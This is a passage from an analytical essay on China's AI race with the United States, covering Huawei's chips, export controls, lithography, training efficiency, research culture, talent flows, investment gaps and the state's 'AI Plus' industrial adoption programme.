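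There have been signs of progress since then. Graylin and colleagues report that Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 on Ascend. DeepSeek uses a programming language called Tile Language to reduce its dependence on Nvidia's CUDA, which lowers performance by only 1 to 2%, according to the minutes. Liang expected Huawei's remaining software problems to be largely over within a year.

### Steering buyers away from Nvidia

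Chinese officials can help Huawei by discouraging companies from buying American chips. In January 2026, just after Washington agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing reportedly urged some companies to pause purchases and use Chinese chips instead, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Beijing later restricted H200 imports.

Many countries have protected young industries in a similar way. Guaranteed customers give Huawei money to expand, and they also find faults in its products. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies have spent years pushing its chips to their limits and reporting what broke. Epoch thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei and may be more willing than American ones to share details of their models.

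In the meantime these companies have less compute. An H200 has about twice the computing speed of an Ascend 950, so a company that gives up 10,000 H200s needs about 20,000 Ascends to replace them. It also has to pay engineers to adapt its models.

Many companies avoid that sacrifice if they can. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest from a Georgetown University project, cites a Chinese report from June that large technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's B300s directly, despite US export controls. Graylin and colleagues found in July that Chinese developers still trained most of their best models on recent Nvidia chips accessed through partners abroad. Washington's November rule on data centres outside China is meant to close this route.

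According to ChinaTalk, Liang said DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did, because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said it bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If a national champion sees these chips this way, their sales partly reflect patriotism and political caution, and are weak evidence of quality.

### Sun Ninghui's three choices

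The computer scientist Sun Ninghui anticipated this dilemma. In his 2024 lecture to the legislature, he set out three paths for Chinese AI computing, labelled A, B and C.

**Path A is to catch up within the American system.** Chinese chipmakers would make their products compatible with CUDA, so developers could switch without rewriting much software. Sun considered this realistic, and most Chinese internet companies were already doing it. But he thought the gap would be hard to close, and might sometimes grow, because Washington restricts Chinese chipmaking and the speed of the chips China can buy.

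**Path B is a closed Chinese system.** Companies would build their own chips, software and specialised models for fields such as the military, weather forecasting and the courts, using factories that China already controls. This would give China a complete system that no foreigner could cut off. Sun objected that a closed system cannot unite most Chinese companies and will struggle to win customers abroad.

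**Path C is an open system that China builds with other countries.** Companies would share chip designs, software standards, data and basic models so that many could make their own AI chips cheaply. Sun wanted Chinese companies to become leading contributors to RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows. He plainly preferred this path.

In practice China is following all three paths. Companies that train on Nvidia chips abroad are on path A. Huawei, with its own chips, network and programming tools, is closest to path B. Tools such as DeepSeek's, which make it easier to move a model from one company's chips to another's, fit path C.

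Path C is attractive because it could weaken Nvidia's hold on developers without making everyone depend on Huawei. But it does less for manufacturing, because chips with an open design still have to be made in a factory, and the best factories use machines that China cannot buy.

### The extreme ultraviolet prototype

In lithography, shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best machines available to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, use 193 nanometres. SMIC can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra step takes time and creates chances for error.

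As a result, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses to make Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million.

Huawei could make up for this with larger chips, but large chips fail more often. If defects fall randomly on a silicon wafer, the share of working chips is roughly:

share that work = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

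Huawei shrank each processor die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, from about 665 square millimetres in its previous chip to about 400 in the Ascend 950. If there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure, the share of working dies would rise from 26% to 45%. Huawei gets more usable chips this way, but each die has less room for transistors.

China has built a working prototype of an EUV machine. According to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions*, which cites Reuters, the machine had not yet produced functioning chips, and commercial production might begin around 2030. People in the Chinese industry gave Graylin and colleagues a similar estimate of about five years in July 2026. They also thought China was more likely to persuade Washington to let it use TSMC's factories than to let it buy EUV machines.

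A prototype proves that Chinese engineers can generate and control the light, but a commercial machine has to print wafers quickly, accurately and reliably, and chipmakers then have to develop a whole production process around it. TSMC will also have improved its own technology by 2030, and Epoch expects its leading process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's.

Huawei is therefore also working on "LogicFolding", a way of stacking transistors in layers, which would fit more into the same area without finer printing. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack its processors in 2028, using much denser layers.

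### Designing chips and models together

Lin saw another opportunity at AGI-Next, asking whether Chinese companies could design the next generation of models and chips together. A general-purpose chip has to run many kinds of model reasonably well. If engineers know exactly what a model will need, they can leave out the features it won't use and get more performance from the same silicon.

Lin had already missed one chance to do this. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, would still be in use in three years, which is how long a new chip takes to develop. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. The two teams could hardly understand each other's explanations, and nothing came of the talks. The Transformer remained dominant, and Lin told the audience that he deeply regretted not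 pushing harder.

Huawei and DeepSeek have since taken some steps in this direction. A model answers a question in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which requires moving a lot of data to and from memory. Huawei makes one version of its Ascend 950 chip for the first stage, with slower memory, and another for the second stage, with scarce high-bandwidth memory.

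DeepSeek has adopted a compact number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and the remark made Chinese chip shares rise sharply, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

DeepSeek has not decided whether to design its own chips, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard's report on the investor meeting, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). Its hesitation is understandable, because chips made for the Transformer could become outdated if researchers find a better model design.

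American companies can also design chips and models together, so doing this helps China catch up only if Chinese companies do it better. Lin thought they might, because poor companies need "algorithm-infrastructure co-optimization" and rich ones have little reason to do it.

### How far can cheaper training go?

Chinese developers have become very good at saving compute. DeepSeek's V2 model, released in 2024, used a new design for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. The design cut the memory needed to 5–13% of the usual amount. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said at AGI-Next that a different training method had doubled what his company's Kimi models learned from each piece of text. He also said a newer design was 6 to 10 times faster.

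Liang believes Chinese companies have a lasting advantage in getting results with less computing power. He told investors that Americans "don't have to do it", so they never develop the ability. According to the minutes, DeepSeek gets results comparable to those of leading American companies with about one-twentieth of their computing power.

To see how much efficiency can achieve, suppose that better methods allow developers to train an equally good model with one-sixth of the compute every year. The time needed to make up for a shortage is then:

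years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(6)

A tenfold gap in compute equals about 1.3 years of progress, and a hundredfold gap equals about 2.6 years. So a Chinese company with a tenth of an American rival's compute could match the rival's current model in about 1.3 years without buying more chips.

A Chinese company with a tenth of an American rival's chips would catch up in about 1.3 years if it became six times more efficient every year and the rival did not improve. If both improve at that rate, the American company still has ten times as much effective compute after 10 years. Chinese efficiency gains spread especially easily because DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish their methods, which an American company can then apply to ten times as many chips.

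The same arithmetic makes DeepSeek's one-twentieth figure less remarkable. The minutes also put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leaders. At a sixfold yearly gain, a company that waits 12 months needs a sixth of the compute, and one that waits 18 months needs about a fifteenth. On these assumptions, most of the saving comes from being late, and DeepSeek's own skill reduces the compute needed by a further factor of 1.4 to 3.3. That is still a real advantage, especially for a company whose founder thought in 2024 that Chinese teams needed four times as much compute as their rivals.

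Efficiency also explains how the lag can be short when the difference in compute is large. Li Guangmi said at AGI-Next that compute at every leading company grows about tenfold a year. If that is right, and methods also improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows 60-fold a year. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be only about seven months behind, which is close to the lag measured in independent tests. To keep the lag at seven months, it would need enough chips to increase its own compute tenfold a year as well.

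### Abundant electricity

Ren and Yao both count electricity among China's strengths. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, and Ren told *People's Daily* that its power stations and grids were excellent. He also mentioned "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national plan to build data centres in the western provinces, where power is cheap, to serve eastern cities.

Cheap power makes other remedies more practical. A cluster of 8,192 weak chips uses more electricity than a smaller cluster of strong chips doing the same work, but a country with spare power can accept the extra consumption.

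The number of chips limits the benefit of extra electricity, which does nothing for a data centre whose chips are already running at full speed. Electricity would help China most if American companies had chips they could not power. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan University scholar, sees power as a real bottleneck for the United States, because companies replace models and chips quickly while power stations and grids often take years to build. But new chips also do more with each unit of power. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as its predecessor, so American companies can expand their computing power faster than their power supply.

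### Does pressure make China stronger?

Many people in China and elsewhere argue that export controls will backfire by forcing China to develop its own technology. There is some evidence for this. Jin and colleagues found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on saving compute, such as by compressing models and adapting them by changing only a few parameters. The controls may not have caused this shift, since cheaper AI is worth having anyway, but Lin and Liang both say that scarcity pushed their teams in this direction.

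Cai was more careful when Guancha.cn asked her in August 2026 whether more American pressure would make China's AI industry stronger. She said it could, but not automatically. She expects higher costs in the short term and a push to replace foreign products in the medium term. In the long term, the pressure may reshape the whole technology ecosystem, and China's abilities might improve sharply, but only after a long process.

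Even that depends on China making progress in several areas at once. Cai's list of hardware weaknesses includes chip design, advanced manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory, packaging (joining processors and memory into one unit) and the software that runs on the chips. Any one of these, if left unsolved, would limit what China can build. Memory is limiting what Huawei can build in 2026, and weaker processors will increasingly do the same by 2028.

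Cai also warned that pressure could make the gap permanent if China responds with "duplicative construction or low-grade substitution". Both are real risks. Liang says too many Chinese companies are building the same kind of model. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all making more of their own chips, and they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of the high-bandwidth memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Competition may eventually produce a better chip than Huawei's Ascend, but until memory is plentiful, every chip one company makes leaves less memory for the others.

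## Do they think China lacks talent, money or willingness to take research risks?

Several Chinese AI developers think China has plenty of able researchers but too few people who will spend years on an idea that may not work. They see their choice of experiments as a deeper problem than the chip shortage, which limits how many experiments they can run.

### The argument about originality

Liang Wenfeng said in the July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk that people often describe Chinese AI as a year or two behind, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He said China would always be a follower unless that changed.

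He thought Chinese technology companies had spent 30 years waiting for others to invent things and then making money from applications. In his view, they lacked confidence and did not know how to organise very talented people. He did not think they lacked capital, since ByteDance and Tencent earn large profits even by world standards. He recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, investors and big companies in China decided the gap was too wide and turned to applications.

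Yao Shunyu of Tencent said at AGI-Next in January 2026 that people in China still prefer safer research problems, such as pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Pretraining is very hard, but others have proved that it works, so Chinese teams are confident of mastering it within months. Nobody yet knows how to give a model long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, or whether it can be done. Yao thought the ability to lead a new paradigm, meaning a new basic method, might be "the core issue China still needs to solve", according to ChinaTalk.

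Tang Jie of Zhipu thought younger researchers were bolder. He joked that his own generation was the unluckiest because the previous one had not retired and the next had already taken over.

### Why do researchers choose safe problems?

One reason is how academics are promoted. H, the engineer interviewed in *Topology of "China AI"*, says people in the industry joke that someone as good as Geoffrey Hinton could rise no higher than professor in China, because the standards for judging academics would not recognise his contribution. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought them a dead end, and later won a Nobel Prize.

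Lin Junyang of Alibaba suggested that Chinese investors are less willing to take risks. He said wealthy Americans kept putting money into early electric cars despite leaking roofs and even fatal accidents, and he did not believe wealthy Chinese people would have done the same.

H adds that American investors know roughly what a start-up should have achieved by each funding round, while Chinese investors have no common standard for AI companies. This may partly explain the attachment to leaderboards that Yao criticised. A company can easily show investors its rank on a public test, but there is no accepted test for continual learning. Yao cited Claude as a counterexample, saying it might not top the programming leaderboards although everyone knew it was one of the most usable models.

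Developers also have to serve customers, which leaves less time and compute for research. Tang said people like Lin needed more time for real innovation, and thought the government might be able to help.

Yao's mildest explanation is that China started later. OpenAI began this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, so Chinese teams have had less time to develop a shared sense of what is worth trying. Yao thought this might explain much of the gap. If so, the gap should fade as they gain experience, but if career rules and cautious investors are the main cause, it will last until those change.

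Yao also warned against treating research culture as a national trait. He thought American laboratories might differ more from one another than they do from Chinese ones.

### What have Chinese laboratories invented?

DeepSeek is the best evidence that Chinese researchers can develop original methods. The attention design that saved so much memory in its V2 model began with one young researcher, who studied how attention mechanisms had developed and decided to design an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. Another AI researcher told Liang's interviewer that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the start because people lacked confidence.

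Other developers have adopted some of DeepSeek's methods. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, had taken up DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a later design that has the model look only at the most relevant earlier pieces of text. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied V2's training setup to his own models. Chan also listed Moonshot's linear attention, which lets a model handle up to a million pieces of text with far less computation.

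Liang said that V2 was "quite ordinary" by American standards and that it surprised people in Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had made it.

These inventions make the Transformer cheaper to train or run. Liang complained that Chinese companies merely copied existing designs, and these inventions go beyond copying. Yao's complaint still applies, because none of them gives models a fundamentally new way to learn.

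Some Chinese scientists doubt that a lack of original breakthroughs matters so much. In an interview translated by CSET, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo accepts that DeepSeek's R1 was not a breakthrough "from 0 to 1" like the Transformer. But he argues that development "from 1 to 100" may have a greater effect, and that R1 achieved this at unprecedented speed.

Poo's argument depends on followers being able to find out what the leaders have done, and so far they mostly have. OpenAI kept the training of its first reasoning model, o1, largely secret in September 2024, but DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight rival, four months later. However, a country that relies on learning from the leaders has to wait for someone else to go first.

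DeepSeek's working conditions may be as important as its methods. According to the leaked minutes of Liang's meeting with investors, which OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates to 20 May 2026, required tasks take up no more than half of researchers' time. They spend the rest on whatever interests them, if compute is available, and rarely work overtime. ChinaTalk contrasts this with "996", the custom in much of China's technology industry of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

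Few companies could copy this arrangement, because DeepSeek had a rich founder who paid for research out of his hedge fund and did not need a popular product. H says that investors who thought DeepSeek's success had given them a direction later realised that nobody could replicate it. The company shows what Chinese researchers can do when they have freedom and chips, but most have less freedom and fewer chips.

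### Is there a shortage of talent?

DeepSeek's researchers are young and mostly trained in China, but the company is less purely home-grown than its reputation suggests. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the team behind DeepSeek's January 2025 model as "entirely educated in China", which the evidence does not support.

In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found career records for 271. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, while 80 had been affiliated with an American one at some point. Those 80 were the most cited group, and most of them now work in China. Liang made a narrower claim in 2024, saying that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas.

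Brookings also points out that China produces more doctorates in science and technology than any other country. Critics say Chinese education rewards rote learning, a complaint similar to Yao's about safe problems. But most of DeepSeek's researchers came through that system, so it does not prevent people from having original ideas.

Chinese institutions now employ more of the world's leading AI researchers than American ones do, at least as measured by papers at NeurIPS, a top AI conference. In 2019, 11% of a sample of NeurIPS authors worked in China and 59% in the United States, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). In 2025, the shares were 40.6% in China and 34.2% in the United States, according to a newer study by the think tank Carnegie China, reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

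This happened mainly because younger researchers stayed in China, as few researchers already in America went back. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions six years later. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries. The ten have had a large effect for such a small group, since they include Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023.

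According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Carnegie China director Damien Ma attributes the shift to both push and pull factors. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot attract researchers to China. Sheehan and Zhuang describe factors that push researchers away from the United States, including long visa delays and American prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers in the United States who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the government.

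Conference papers probably understate America's strength, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish little of their most valuable work. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index finds that the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country "by far", but that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017 (Rogelberg, 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*).

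H thinks Chinese observers underestimate the best people in Silicon Valley and says OpenAI's depth of expertise is sometimes unmatched in China. People with such experience seem to be scarce enough that companies compete for them. When DeepSeek raised money in 2026, it reportedly made investors promise not to recruit its staff or encourage them to start rival companies (GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026)).

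The evidence therefore supports Yao and Liang's view that China has enough good researchers to compete. But counting conference papers cannot show how many of those researchers are working on risky ideas.

### What does the 23-to-1 investment gap measure?

China is very short of money by one well-known measure, the AI Index's estimate of private investment in AI. In 2025 this was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* shows that other measures give smaller gaps.

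| What it measures | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Money raised by AI start-ups, first quarter of 2026 | $172 billion (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI only) | $16.2 billion | 11 |
| Capital spending by large technology companies, 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | 7.5 |
| The same, forecast for 2026 | $791 billion | $118 billion | 6.7 |

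The 23-to-1 figure compares what private investors put into AI companies. It leaves out most of what large companies spend on their own data centres, most government money and the money companies raise by selling shares to the public. DeepSeek, China's most famous AI developer, probably added nothing to the Chinese total for 2025, because Liang's hedge fund funded it until 2026.

Capital spending is a better guide to who can buy compute. The American lead by this measure is much smaller and is shrinking as a ratio, but in dollars it is forecast to grow from $368 billion in 2025 to $673 billion in 2026.

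Chinese start-ups are also raising money much faster than before. They took in more in the first three months of 2026 than the AI Index recorded for the whole of 2025, although the two totals use different counting methods. DeepSeek then raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside round, according to an article translated by Sinocism (2026). Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself and Tencent put in 10 billion.

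**State funds** narrow the gap a little more. China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) in 2025, and Chan mentions a separate $138 billion venture fund whose main targets include robots and other "embodied AI". In 2026, officials were reportedly considering spending about 2 trillion yuan over five years, or roughly $59 billion a year, on a national network of data centres. Even if all of that were added to what Chinese companies already plan to spend, large American technology companies would still outspend China about 4.5 to 1.

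Officials may gain more influence than their money alone would buy. Of the 50 billion yuan DeepSeek raised, the national AI fund supplied only 1 billion, for a stake of about 0.25%, but its investment may signal to other investors that Beijing approves.

**Stock listings** are the other new source of money. Rogelberg reports that new listings in Hong Kong raised $110 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the most in five years. The figure is probably in Hong Kong dollars, or about US$14 billion, and seems to include companies outside AI. Listings still help start-ups indirectly, because investors who can sell their shares can put the money into new companies. But shareholders who want quick profits may be no more willing to fund risky research than the investors Lin complained about.

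### Why do Chinese companies earn so little from business software?

American technology companies can spend so much partly because they sell computing power and software to businesses worldwide. Lee cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China's largest cloud companies earn 90 to 95% of their revenue at home, where few people pay for chatbots.

Yao said that many AI products for businesses still come from the United States because customers there are more willing to pay, for example $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $20 or $50. He said selling to businesses in China is so difficult that many Chinese teams look for customers abroad. Yang Qiang also mentioned reluctance to pay and corporate culture as obstacles, but thought both were changing.

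Price wars help customers and spread AI, but they leave developers with even less money for research. When DeepSeek released V2 in 2024, it charged about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company still made a small profit. ByteDance, Alibaba and others soon cut their prices too, though Liang believed their costs were much higher.

The strain shows in company accounts. Alibaba's capital spending rose by 75% in the second quarter of 2026, to 67.7 billion yuan, while its net profit fell by 75%. It then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for more AI. InnoLight, a Chinese maker of optical parts for data centres, tripled its sales abroad in the first half of the year, but its sales in mainland China grew by less than 8%.

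Poor sales also discourage originality. A company that is losing money has good reason to copy what works, because it can't afford failed experiments as easily as one with large, steady profits. In 2024 Liang distinguished money from confidence, saying that more investment did not mean more innovation. He had a point, since otherwise the biggest companies would have made all the discoveries. But the distinction is less clear than he made it sound, because it is easier for a founder to be confident when he can invest 20 billion yuan of his own.

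Yao planned to begin with Tencent itself. A firm with 100,000 employees can use its own AI for real work and learn from the results, while a start-up has to buy such data. Yang Qiang suggested learning from Palantir, an American software company that adapts general AI tools to each customer's business.

### What would the remedies cost?

At AGI-Next, Li Guangmi appealed for **patient funding** that would give young researchers compute for three to five years. He hoped this would give China several scientists like Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

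The state could pay for this because it does not need a quick return. But local officials, whose superiors judge them on jobs and growth, may not like projects that produce nothing for five years. Lee adds that public money cannot make customers want AI services, so some of the new data centres could stand half empty.

Universities could take on more of the risky work. Tang said that companies once had 10,000 AI chips while professors had none or one. By early 2026 he thought the difference might be only tenfold, and he expected academics to contribute more new ideas. But as long as China cannot make or buy enough chips, giving more to universities would leave fewer for companies. If H is right about how universities judge professors, universities would also have to change their promotion rules, or academics would use the new chips for the same safe problems.

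China has also tried **recruiting abroad** by introducing a visa for scientists and offering generous grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. The results have been poor so far. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

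The same study found that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had risen over three years, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). This probably refers to their share of the American workforce, because the study also found that more Chinese researchers were staying in China.

Liang never relied on recruiting from abroad. In 2024 he conceded that the 50 best people in the field might all work elsewhere, but thought it might be possible to develop people of that calibre at home.

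Beijing's **travel limits** are meant to keep the talent China already has. On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that founders of well-known AI start-ups and executives of strategically important companies needed permission to go abroad. The rule also applied to some executives' spouses and children, even for short trips. Officials had restricted travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early in the year, and planned to restrict more people.

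New border rules also let the authorities stop engineers, founders and specialists from leaving (Prior, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, 2026). The rules took effect that month, according to 星島日報's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026).

Officials had become more worried about losing people and technology after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo the deal. Losing even one engineer can matter a great deal, because that person may know which experiments failed and why, and companies seldom publish that. But most of China's leading researchers were already staying, so the limits address a fairly small loss of talent.

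They also cut researchers off from the informal knowledge that people pick up by working together. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, said in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that "what stops moving is the tacit layer." Li thought famous researchers and founders might still find ways to cross borders, but expected students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs to move less freely. That would hurt China most in the uncertain areas Yao described, where researchers can't yet copy a finished method from a paper.

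Bloomberg suggested that the limits could push ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. The policy also makes recruitment harder, because a Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of following Yang Zhilin home now has to consider whether Beijing would let the family leave again.

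## Can wide use in industry make up for weaker models?

China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, less private money for AI and slightly weaker models, but it has far more factories. Many Chinese scholars and officials hope the factories will matter more, because AI is worth little until people use it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) quotes Baidu's chief executive as saying that China "probably cannot match" what Google and OpenAI invest in training, "but we are closer to the applications".

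JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes this as a different theory of how countries win at AI. The United States is betting that the best models bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China that wide adoption will count for more. The Chinese argument has four steps:

1. Most of the gains from AI come from using it.
2. China has more factories and other settings in which to use it.
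3. Use produces data and experience.
4. Data and experience improve later AI systems, which companies then use more.

If the claims about gains and factories are true, China could profit from AI as much as the United States does, even if its models stay behind. Wide use would also improve China's AI only if the claims about data are true too.

Simple arithmetic shows how much extra use China would need:

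total gain = number of uses × average gain per use

If a Chinese model produces 20% less value per use than an American one, China needs 25% more uses to produce the same total value. If it produces half as much per use, China needs twice as many uses.

### Huang Ping's case for going "from 1 to 10"

Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, set out a full version of the argument in a September 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. Huang thinks China is weak at inventing new things (going "from 0 to 1") but strong at improving inventions, producing them cheaply and selling them widely (going "from 1 to 10"), as it showed with high-speed rail, mobile payments and electric cars.

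Huang attributes the weakness to culture, drawing on Wu Guosheng, a philosopher of science at Tsinghua University. Wu thinks Chinese tradition values learning for practical use far more than knowledge for its own sake. This explanation is hard to test, and Chinese developers give more ordinary reasons for avoiding risky research, such as promotion rules and cautious investors. If the developers are right, China could become more inventive sooner than Huang expects.

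China's strengths include an industrial base that covers every category in the United Nations' classification. In the region around Shenzhen and Hong Kong, a manufacturer can find everything from raw materials to logistics within 100 kilometres. Huang argues that as AI moves into mass use, success will depend on whose technology is "most usable, cheap and reliable".

Huang therefore wants China to aim at "not losing", which means keeping up with each generation of the most urgent technologies without trying to match the United States in everything. Huang also warns against spending too much on basic research, because foreigners block China's access to technologies but not to basic science. Instead, Huang wants the state to act as a customer. Hospitals, schools and state-owned energy and telecoms companies should try out Chinese AI even before it is mature, while the market chooses the technical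 methods.

The advice depends on China staying close behind the United States. Huang also writes that AI may become the "operating system" of human society, and that whoever takes the lead first may set the rules. In that case, coming a distant second would be very damaging. But Huang argues that neither country can soon dominate the other, because they are in a "stalemate" within the same generation of technology.

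Huang also sees weaknesses in Chinese industry. After two years of field research, Huang's team reported that scientists and companies mostly place China at a "medium technology" level, with clear gaps in high-end chips, precision instruments and industrial software. The gap in industrial software is a problem for the argument that wide use can make up for weaker models, because factories need that software to use AI.

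Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a related but more modest claim to Guancha.cn in August 2026. She said the competition was moving from scarcity to diffusion, meaning that countries used to compete over who had the most capable AI and now also compete over how fast capabilities spread and how widely people use them. On her account, China is strong in diffusion, but the competition over capability continues, and chips, compute, data and industrial ecosystems remain scarce.

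### AI Plus, from the State Council to the factory

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the founding document of AI Plus, covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035 is for China to have fully entered a "smart society" stage.

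The targets apply to "new generation" smart devices and to agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks. They do not require 90% of companies to use AI. The devices include phones, computers, cars, robots and wearables, and the State Council did not say how to combine them into one figure. If AI phones count, China could get much of the way to 90% as people replace their old phones, without any change in its factories.

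Ministries have written more concrete plans for their own fields. Eight agencies published MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) in January, with these targets for 2027:

- three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI that other companies can copy
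- 1,000 companies to serve as benchmarks

The agencies also encourage local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of trying AI. The National Development and Reform Commission's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) sets out the energy authorities' plan, and CSET's *AI + Education Action Plan* contains one for schools.

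State-owned companies provide much of the early demand. Their regulator has published about 100 model uses in 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026). At the steelmaker Baowu, for example, an AI controller manages a furnace from mixing the ingredients to tapping the steel and removing the slag. It brings in tens of millions of yuan a year, which is useful but small for the world's largest steel producer.

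Provinces and cities then adapt the programme to their own industries. Chongqing has a five-year AI plan that favours robots and agents for particular industries, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). China has also set up more than 30 pilot bases, where companies can test AI before using it widely. At one in Jinan, Inspur Yunzhou is working on industrial software, which Huang counts among China's weaknesses. It plans 20 demonstration uses and wants to make Chinese software "easy to use" instead of merely "usable".

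All this resembles Huang's advice that the state act as a customer. But the State Council did not accept the advice to hold back on basic research. In the same document, it called for faster "from zero to one" scientific discoveries and breakthroughs in AI chips.

### One factory and its data

Ngor Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cites a factory in Guangdong as an example of how industrial use might improve AI. The factory's high-definition cameras send pictures over a 5G network to an AI system that inspects quality. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, and the factory saves more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

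Luong describes a loop that would work roughly like this in such a factory:

1. Engineers take a small vision model and train it on pictures from the production line.
2. The model runs on a computer in or near the factory and flags faulty products.
3. The cameras keep collecting pictures, including some that the model judges wrongly.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the new pictures, and the factory gives it harder work, which produces richer data.

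Each cycle is faster and cheaper than training a frontier model and does not need the most advanced chips, so US export controls would do little to stop it.

The savings in Guangdong are good evidence that AI can be useful in a factory, but much weaker evidence that using it there improves the model. Luong gives no figures for how much the model improved after retraining, and the factory could have saved the same amount with a model that never improved.

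A single factory also produces limited data for training a model. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts a day and one in 1,000 is faulty. Its cameras collect only 10 pictures of faults a day, along with 9,990 nearly identical pictures of good parts. A crack that affects one part in a million would appear about once every 100 days. If 100 such factories pooled their pictures, they would collect about one picture of that crack a day.

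China's advantage in factories therefore depends partly on whether companies share data, and many don't. Tang Jie of Zhipu wrote in *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered", according to Luong. Cai mentions inconsistent standards, too few specialists to label the data and difficulty moving it between institutions. China Policy's *MIIT launches initiative to address data infrastructure bottlenecks* reports that the government sees industrial data as a bottleneck, because poor coordination between companies, platforms and regions makes the data hard to use for training.

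Companies also have good reasons to keep their data to themselves. A rival could learn from pictures of faults how a factory works and how often it fails. Officials want companies to appoint chief data officers, and accounting rules from 2023 let them record some data as an asset. These measures may encourage companies to collect more data, but they give them little reason to share it.

The government has more power over state-owned companies. Four groups of these companies, in energy, transport, low-carbon development and finance, have put together more than 1,000 datasets, according to Science and Technology Daily. If the loop works on a national scale, it will probably work first in industries like these, where one owner can tell many companies to cooperate.

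### Does China really use AI more?

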